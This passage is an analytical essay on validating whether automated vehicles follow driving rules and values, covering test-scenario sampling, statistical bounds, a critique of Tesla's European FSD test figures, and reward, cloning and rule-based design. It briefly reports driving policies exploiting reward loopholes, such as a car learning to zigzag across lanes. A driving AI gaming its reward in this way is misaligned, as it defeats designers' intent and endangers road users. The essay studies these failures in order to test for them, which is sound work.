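A count of violations means little unless we know which stop signs the car faced. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* explains how Germany's PEGASUS project describes scenarios at four levels of detail. For a stop sign, they could be:

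- **Functional:** The car approaches a stop sign while a cyclist crosses from the right.
- **Logical:** The approach speed is 20 to 50 km/h, and the sign becomes visible 15 to 60 metres before the line.
- **Concrete:** The speed is 40 km/h and the sign becomes visible at 25 metres.
- **Test case:** The description also fixes the weather, the road surface and the cyclist's path, so that someone else can repeat the test.

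The ranges can include cases that are nearly impossible. At 50 km/h, with the sign visible from only 15 metres, the car must brake at 6.4 m/s² even if it reacts instantly. The tester should decide beforehand whether rolling over the line counts as a failure in such cases.

Six conditions with ten values each give a million combinations, so the tester has to choose which ones to test. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming both to represent real traffic and to cover its dangerous corner cases. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) says a relatively small number of cases chosen this way could measure performance in a wide variety of traffic.

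Adding dangerous cases to a test makes failures easier to find, but it distorts the failure rate. Suppose trees hide one stop sign in 100, and the car fails at 10 per cent of hidden signs and 0.1 per cent of visible ones. If half the signs in the test are hidden, the car fails about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent on the road. The tester can correct for this by weighting each result by how common the case is in real traffic.

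Testers can use the same correction in simulators. If a simulator makes other cars cut in 100 times as often as they really do, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes simulated motorway traffic with dangerous behaviour added. Tests in this traffic measured accident rates as accurately as tests in ordinary simulated traffic, but several orders of magnitude faster. To apply the correction to hidden stop signs, the tester would first have to find out how common they are.

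### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the car breaks the rule with probability *p* at each sign, independently of the other signs. The chance of *n* stops without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the tester sees no violations in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true violation rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one violation more than 95 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

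Repeated trials at the same junction are not independent. If a car passes each of 300 signs 100 times and the result depends almost entirely on the sign, 30,000 trials without a failure provide little more evidence than 300 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 per cent.

### Tesla's fixed routes in Europe

As part of its European submission, Tesla tested FSD on one fixed route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. Each test was an encounter with a road feature, such as a crossing. Tesla reports over 230,000 tests with no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9 per cent of the 6,974 tests at roundabouts and all 1,181 tests of giving way to trams.

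Tesla's table adds up to 2,267 failures in 233,021 tests, or about 1 per cent. But all these tests come from 611 drives over six routes with a combined length of about 222 km, so the car met the same roundabouts repeatedly.

The failures also cluster. Tesla's daytime results come in six sets, presumably one for each city. The car left the motorway 507 times without a failure in five of the sets, but failed 26 times out of 113 in the sixth, perhaps always at the same exit. The combined failure rate of 4 per cent is therefore not typical of any set. At roundabouts, the car failed 4.3 per cent of the daytime tests in one set and 0.4 per cent across the other five.

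Tesla gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.67 to 99.15 per cent for the roundabout pass rate. The calculation treats every test as independent, so the interval is too narrow as an estimate of how the car would do at roundabouts elsewhere. Tesla says it used the exact binomial method, but its figures match Wilson's formula, which gives narrower intervals for small samples. Tesla gives a lower limit of 34 per cent for two passes out of two, while the exact method gives 16 per cent.

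For trams, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.25 per cent, or about one failure in 400. But all the daytime tram tests are in one of the six sets, so they probably cover only a few places in one city.

Tesla also set the standard for passing, which was that a safety driver it had trained did not take over. Drivers were supposed to take over when necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation, and only takeovers within the chosen scenarios counted.

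Driver takeovers are a poor measure of whether the car obeys stop signs. Drivers took over in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, but when a car approaches the line at walking pace, the driver has to guess whether it will stop. Tesla records a pass if the driver lets the car roll through, and a failure if the driver brakes too early, even though the car might have stopped. So the true share of missed stops could be higher or lower than 7 per cent. Tesla could check at least the tests without a takeover by running a speed monitor on the recordings.

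Tesla chose difficult routes, did not train the system on them and says that they are not statistically representative, so the car may do better in ordinary driving. The results are useful for finding weaknesses. Stop signs and bus lanes stand out, each with a failure rate of about 7 per cent.

### Why a good crash record is not enough

A car can break a rule thousands of times without crashing. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million kilometres, passes a stop sign every 5 km and rolls through all of them when the road looks clear. If each roll adds a one in ten million chance of a crash, the fleet has 0.02 extra crashes per million kilometres, about 2 per cent more than it would have with full stops. It would take around 10,000 crashes, or ten billion kilometres, to distinguish that difference from chance, whereas a monitor that checks for full stops would detect the problem at the first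 junction.

Total injury crashes can also fall while some road users become less safe. If crashes that injure car occupants fall from 90 to 40 per 100 million kilometres and crashes that injure cyclists rise from 10 to 20, the total falls by 40 per cent while cyclists are hurt twice as often. For this reason, Koopman and Widen argue that lower net risk is not enough. They also want autonomous vehicles to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving that would be negligent in a human.

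That seems right, since a court would not accept 20 years without a crash as an excuse for running a red light. The crash record is still essential for judging overall safety, because a car could pass every monitor and crash in a way nobody had written a monitor for.

### Finding the cause of a violation

When the monitor finds a violation, the tester can replay the drive using the true state instead of the one the car perceived. If the car now stops, the fault was in sensing. If it still plans to roll through, the fault was in the planner or policy. If it planned to stop but didn't, the tester should check the brakes and the control software. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about red lights separate detection from planning in a similar way.

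An end-to-end network may have no explicit state to replace, so the tester can instead edit the camera images, for example by making a faded sign clear, and see whether the car stops. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which tested four open-source driving systems, stresses that simulated scenarios must fit the road layout and traffic rules and allow this kind of diagnosis. If a cyclist appears from nowhere 2 metres ahead of the car, the tester can't learn anything about the car's values from the crash.

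Each method also allows checks that need no driving. With a clone, the tester can run the monitor on the demonstrations and count full stops separately for night, rain, snow and quiet junctions. Tesla's operators recorded 201,507 miles of training data in Germany but only 37,772 in Finland. A tester worried about icy junctions would need to know how many of the Finnish miles were driven in winter and how many stops they include. The tester should run extra tests in conditions with few examples.

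With a state machine, the tester can read the guards and feed them false inputs to see how large an error they tolerate. If the car aims to stop half a metre before the line, a position error of 70 centimetres can put its front over it. The tester should then measure how often the car's position has an error that large. The tester should also record which guards took effect during the tests, because a run without failures gives no evidence about an exception it never triggered.

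A reinforcement learner's reward needs to be checked. The tester can calculate the reward for stopping fully at a junction and for rolling through it, then repeat this where stopping causes a longer delay. Running the monitor on the drives that earned the most reward also helps. A violation among them means that either the penalty is too small or the policy has found a loophole. Someone other than the reward's designer should write the monitor, because otherwise the monitor could contain the same loophole, as the red-light count in the Tartu simulator did.

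If the car has an action filter, the tester should count how often the filter intervenes and run the policy without it in simulation, because the policy may rely on the filter to stop the car.

### Testing again after an update

A test run without failures is evidence only about the software version tested, because an update can change behaviour that engineers did not intend to change, as in Waymo's school-bus recall.

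A test car that passes 40 stop signs an hour for eight hours a day would need 94 days to repeat 30,000 road trials for each release. A shorter test can easily miss a change for the worse. If an update doubles the violation rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the new version has a 14 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 stops without a violation.

Engineers can test an update more efficiently by running the old and new versions in simulation on the same recorded approaches, including every past failure. If the two versions behave differently at 12 of 10,000 junctions, an engineer can examine all 12. The monitor can also record how long each car stood still. If the typical stop falls from 1.8 seconds to 1.1, every drive still passes, but the engineers have an early warning. Road tests are still necessary because the simulator may not reproduce changes the update made to the car's sensing.

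### Tests of common sense

Monitors work well for values with a measurable condition. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding tests of something broader, common sense, to tests on the rules of the road. Society gives human drivers a short test and presumes that common sense will guide them in situations it didn't cover. The paper argues that autonomous vehicles should not get this presumption. Like the trolley problem, the proposed tests use revealing choices, but they start from more practical premises.

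They want a car's driving to have six properties:

- **Safe:** It doesn't harm people or expose them to unreasonable risk.
- **Predictable:** People can anticipate what it will do from what it has done before.
- **Reasonable:** It doesn't offend people's sense of logic or justice.
- **Uniform:** It treats situations that seem alike in the same way.
- **Comfortable:** It feels smooth, both physically and psychologically.
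- **Explainable:** People can follow why it did what it did.

Some of these values are easy to test. For uniformity, a tester can change only the colour of a cyclist's jacket and check that the car leaves the cyclist the same amount of room. For predictability, people can watch a recording that stops as the car slows near a crossing, then predict whether it will let a pedestrian go first. If most of them expect it to give way and it drives on, the car is dangerous to pedestrians, even if it broke no rule.

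Reasonableness is harder to test because what is reasonable can conflict with the law. De Freitas and colleagues think a car should know when to break a rule and by how much. Most people would find it reasonable to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, but many would also accept rolling through an empty junction. A tester who relies on public opinion would pass the rolling stop, so the legal monitor has to remain a separate test.

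Most of the tests and methods others have developed since then measure competence and crashes. The University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) presents an independent closed-track test for level 4 vehicles. The industry group AVSC has published a method for specifying driving behaviours and deriving measurements from them, which it describes as a starting point for further assessment.

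*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines a driver licensing test with a "driving intelligence test" that measures crash rates. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 scenarios and crashed about once every 330 miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tests 14 basic skills, from responding to traffic lights to dealing with other road users. The crash types it covers made up 63.3 per cent of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. Basing tests on common crash types is a sensible way to assess safety, but it can leave out values that rarely affect crashes, such as the courtesy of letting a waiting driver merge.

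Human ratings could fill part of this gap. Cecchini and colleagues had people judge videos of fictional drivers, and a tester could do the same with recordings of the car. Raters could watch the car and a driving examiner handle the same merge, without knowing which was which, and say whether each drove reasonably.

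## Which method suits which kind of value

A developer has to choose a method before there is a car to test. Di and colleagues propose choosing by two properties of the driving task, which are how far the developer can specify the right behaviour in advance (programmability) and how easily they can define the result and measure it in a reasonable time. They recommend imitation when the behaviour is easy to specify, as in parking or stopping at a stop sign, and reinforcement learning when the behaviour is hard to specify but the result is easy to measure, as in merging.

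### Paying for behaviour or for results

Both properties come from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one person (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest. In *Agency Theory*, Eisenhardt (1989) compares a shop cashier with a technology entrepreneur. An employer can say in advance what a cashier should do and see whether she does it, so an hourly wage works. Nobody can write down an entrepreneur's job in that way, so pay depends on results, for example through shares, but the entrepreneur then bears the risk of bad luck.

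Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested the theory on 54 small shops in a Californian shopping centre. Shops where selling took more skill and service were more likely to pay commission. A formula based on this and three other factors, such as how closely managers could watch the staff, correctly classified 45 of the shops as paying salaries or commission. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33. The results support the theory as a description of how shops pay people, but Eisenhardt didn't test whether shops that followed it did better.

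Di and colleagues acknowledge that a car is not much like an employee. Economists usually treat an employee's preferences as fixed, whereas designers choose a car's reward and then have to train the car to pursue it. A contract with gaps may be a closer parallel. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers unavoidably misspecify rewards, much as the parties to a contract can't cover every situation. In one case that Di and colleagues cite, a car trained to control the speed of traffic on a multi-lane road learned to zigzag across the lanes.

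Measurement costs also differ between autonomous cars and human drivers. Di and colleagues say that controlling behaviour is expensive because a company has to monitor it closely. That is true of a human delivery driver, but an autonomous car can record its own speed and position many times a second. Crashes are much harder to measure because they are rare. Under agency theory, a principal should pay for behaviour when they can observe it. For cars, this favours controlling behaviour directly wherever someone can specify it.

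### Why a full stop should be written

Behaviour can be controlled directly without being copied. A full stop is one of the easiest behaviours to specify, yet a clone of ordinary drivers learns the rolling stop. Di and colleagues describe behaviour-based control as explicit programming that follows predefined rules. That fits a state machine well, but not a clone, which is never given the rule.

One proposal is to train only on safe demonstrations, which requires a developer to write a test for a full stop and run it on every clip. Once the test exists, an engineer can build much the same condition into the car as an action filter. The selected clips are still useful for teaching the car how to approach and leave the junction. But the developer has to discard almost all the recordings of ordinary drivers, and a car trained on the rest may still not stop.

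Di and colleagues also suggest training in stages, using rules or cloning first for simple tasks such as stop signs, then rewards for merging. The later stage could undo the earlier one. Suppose the car stops fully at 99.9 per cent of signs after the first stage, and the merging reward gives one point for each second saved. Rolling through a sign saves three seconds, so the fine-tuning formula given earlier multiplies the odds of a full stop by e^(−3/β). If β is 0.5, the share of full stops falls to 71 per cent. To prevent this, the developer has to include stop signs in the second stage's reward or enforce the stop with a filter.

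Di and colleagues call their scheme coarse and recommend combining methods for complex tasks. That is sensible, but agency theory offers little guidance on how to combine them. Di and colleagues found only a few studies of how to combine monitoring with payment by results, and the findings are hard to apply to cars.

They also leave out a case that Eisenhardt takes from the management scholar William Ouchi. When nobody can specify the behaviour or measure the result, an organisation can choose people who share its goals and train them in its ways. Behaviour cloning seems closer to this than to monitoring, because the developer chooses good drivers and hopes the car picks up their habits. This suggests a different division of work, in which developers should write down the behaviour they can specify, reward the results they can measure, and use demonstrations or human judgements for what people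 can only recognise.

### The methods compared

The table rates each method on its own, assuming the car senses the scene correctly. "Written" means state-based modelling and "reward" means reinforcement learning. An asterisk marks a rating with some support from an experiment or from experience on the road, and the other ratings are based on argument.

| Kind of value | Method | Represent | Enforce | Inspect | Change |
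|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Cloning | Fair | Poor* | Fair | Poor |
| | Written | Good | Good | Good* | Good* |
| | Reward | Good | Fair* | Fair | Fair |
| Ranked priorities | Cloning | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| | Written | Good* | Good* | Good | Fair |
| | Reward | Fair* | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Trade-off | Cloning | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| | Written | Good* | Good | Good | Fair |
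| | Reward | Good* | Fair* | Fair | Fair* |
| Manner of driving | Cloning | Good | Fair* | Poor | Poor |
| | Written | Poor* | Poor | Good | Fair |
| | Reward | Fair* | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Contested choice | Cloning | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| | Written | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| | Reward | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Cloning can represent a prohibition if every clip obeys it, and an inspector can check the clips. The evidence that it enforces prohibitions poorly is thin because it comes mainly from the Tesla that rolled through a stop sign in 2023. Ranking the rules matters only when they conflict, and recordings seldom show such conflicts. A clone can learn the trade-offs that drivers make, but an inspector won't find a number for them. To change any value, the developer has to change the data and retrain the network. Cloning does worst on contested choices because the recordings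 come from people in cars and don't capture the views of cyclists.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) claims that imitation is often safer and more interpretable than reinforcement learning. It is safer during training, because the car doesn't have to learn by trial and error. The interpretability claim is less convincing, since both methods usually produce a network that nobody can read. With reinforcement learning, an inspector can read the reward, unless it is itself a network trained on human ratings. That exception is why the table lists rewards as poor for inspecting a manner of driving.

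Written prohibitions are easy to inspect and change, as Tesla's rolling-stop recall showed. Changing a ranking or a trade-off is harder, because one edit can alter decisions about other values. Tests of planners by Censi's and Geisslinger's teams, mostly in simulation, support the good ratings for representing rankings and trade-offs. Written rules get a poor rating for manner of driving because NVIDIA found that, among the drives it collected, most of those that scored badly on such rules seemed reasonable to people. Contested choices get good ratings only because someone has to settle them before an engineer can write the rule.

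The evidence on whether rewards can enforce prohibitions is mixed. The two policies that Sisask and colleagues trained without a stop-line penalty had stop-sign violation rates between 0.46 and 2.13 on three sets of CARLA routes. GIGAFLOW's policy had rates of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03. A penalty may explain the difference, but Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements in the GIGAFLOW paper about its reward at stop lines. Even a rate that rounds to zero doesn't guarantee that a policy will always obey the rule, so enforcement is rated fair in the table.

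Rewards enforce rankings between values poorly, because a large enough gain in a lower-ranked value can outweigh any fixed penalty for violating a higher one. In Dargasz's bridge experiment, the weight needed to get the right behaviour also depended on where the agent started. Rewards are better suited to trade-offs. EthicAR reduced simulated risk to other road users, and policies that receive the weights as inputs can change their driving without retraining, although they don't respond equally well to every setting. For manner of driving, training on human ratings improved a network's plans for new scenes.

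### Questions to ask, in order

A developer or regulator can turn these comparisons into a series of questions:

1. **Do people disagree about what the car should do?** If so, someone with the authority to decide should settle it first. Otherwise, the choice of data or weights will settle it without anyone noticing.
2. **Can software check the value before the car acts?** If so, write it as a condition, with any exceptions and its rank among other rules.
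3. **Can other gains outweigh the value, and can people say by how much?** If so, use a cost in the planner when the consequences appear within a few seconds, and a reward when they take longer.
4. **Can people recognise the value but not write it down?** If good drivers usually show it, clone them. If they don't, collect human judgements of alternative trajectories and train on those.
5. **Would even a rare failure be unacceptable?** If so, add a written limit on whatever part of the value software can measure, and test the car with and without it.

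The questions start with disagreement because no training method can resolve it. Written conditions come before learned ones because they are easier to inspect and correct. The last question applies even when an earlier one has identified a method, so many values will need two methods. The three examples below rest mostly on argument, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### Staying stopped for a school bus

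There is little disagreement about this value, and the rule, to stay put while the bus's signals are active, is easy to write.

A reward would be a poor way to teach a car to wait for a stopped school bus. If each second saved is worth one point, the expected penalty for leaving early must be more than 60 points for a bus that takes a minute to load, and more than 180 for one that takes three minutes. Behaviour cloning is also risky, because some drivers pass stopped school buses and the recordings may contain few long waits.

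The written rule still needs a trained network to recognise the signals, and someone has to decide how certain the network must be before the car moves. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 buses with active signals and 100,000 without. At one setting, the network misses 1 in 1,000 active signals and wrongly detects signals on 2 per cent of the other buses, so the fleet commits 10 violations and makes 2,000 needless stops. At a more cautious setting, it misses only 1 in 10,000 but wrongly detects signals on 10 per cent of the other buses, resulting in 1 violation and 10,000 needless stops.

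The cars therefore make about 890 needless stops for each violation avoided. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, they wait more than seven hours in total. This seems reasonable for protecting children, but the stopped cars also delay everyone behind them, including ambulances. Waymo's recall shows the danger of letting the need to make way override the rule about school buses. A safer exception would let the car pull over for an ambulance only if it doesn't pass the bus.

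### Courtesy when merging

Di and colleagues assign merging to reinforcement learning because the result is easy to measure. In one of their examples, a successful lane change earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0. This reward doesn't measure courtesy, because a car that forces its way in earns the same point as one that waits for a suitable gap.

Engineers can measure part of courtesy. Suppose a car pulls in 15 metres ahead of another car that is closing at 5 metres per second. If the driver behind takes a second to react, she has to brake at 1.25 m/s² to avoid a collision, or at 2.5 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres. A reward can penalise the harder braking. But on its own, this penalty favours a car that waits at the end of the slip road for several minutes and holds up everyone behind it.

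Agency theory offers a better way to score this. An employer can judge each agent against others doing similar work under similar conditions, and Di and colleagues suggest using relative performance in a car's reward. A developer could compare how long the car waits to merge and how much braking it causes with the same measures for driving examiners at the same junction in similar traffic. Comparing the car only with others in its fleet would miss any inconsiderate driving they all share.

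Demonstrations can supply some of what the reward leaves out. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used a simple reward of 1 point for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. A policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. Adding a penalty for driving differently from a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7 per cent. A policy trained by imitation alone, on 52 days of driving, caused a collision in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

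In one example, the policy trained without human data drives through narrow gaps, while the one trained with human data waits for others to pass. This is promising for courtesy, but the evidence is indirect because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the test couldn't show whether a real driver would have had to brake.

The combination also increased how often the policy left the road, from 0.6 per cent of scenes without human data to 1.4 per cent.

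Merging needs a written limit too, such as never pulling in if the driver behind would have to brake harder than 3 m/s². Engineers have to set it loosely enough for the car to merge in heavy traffic. If they require the gap of 22 or 40 metres calculated earlier for a car at 72 km/h, the car may never find one during rush hour. The limit should therefore prevent dangerous merges, while the demonstrations and ratings teach the car to be considerate.

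### Sharing risk between passengers and cyclists

People disagree about how much risk a car's passengers should accept to protect a cyclist, so someone has to settle this before engineers choose a method. Suppose moving 20 centimetres towards the oncoming lane reduces a cyclist's risk of serious injury from 5 to 3 in ten million and raises the passengers' risk from 1 to 2 in ten million. The car should move over if everyone counts equally, but not if the passengers count more than twice as much as the cyclist.

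Cloning leaves this decision to the recorded drivers, who were all inside cars. A reward can include it, but only if the designers distinguish between the people at risk. In the Tartu simulator, the collision penalty rises with speed but is the same for hitting a bicycle as a bus. The researchers also left the type of object out of the state, because the perception software on their real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Their policy can only infer the type from features such as size and speed.

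Di and colleagues suggest basing safety penalties on legal liability. This gives designers a number for each penalty, but people might choose a different one. Where liability depends on fault, the car would give less weight to injuring a cyclist whom a court would blame for the crash. A regulator should decide whether that is acceptable before a company builds it into a reward function.

A written cost in the planner seems the best place for the agreed weights, because a regulator can read them and compare them with the decision. The planner still needs a trained network to predict what the cyclist will do. If the network underestimates her risk by half, the planner will calculate that moving over reduces it from 2.5 to 1.5 in ten million. This reduction only equals the extra risk to the passengers. The error therefore has the same effect as giving the passengers twice the cyclist's weight,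 even though the weights in the code are equal.

A minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres provides some protection against such errors, but it can cause delays. If the car has to follow a cyclist at 15 km/h along a 300-metre street instead of driving at 30 km/h, the trip takes 36 seconds longer for the car and everyone behind it. Whoever sets the weights should decide whether to accept that delay. Testers should then measure how much room the car leaves cyclists on real roads, because reading the weights won't reveal a prediction error.
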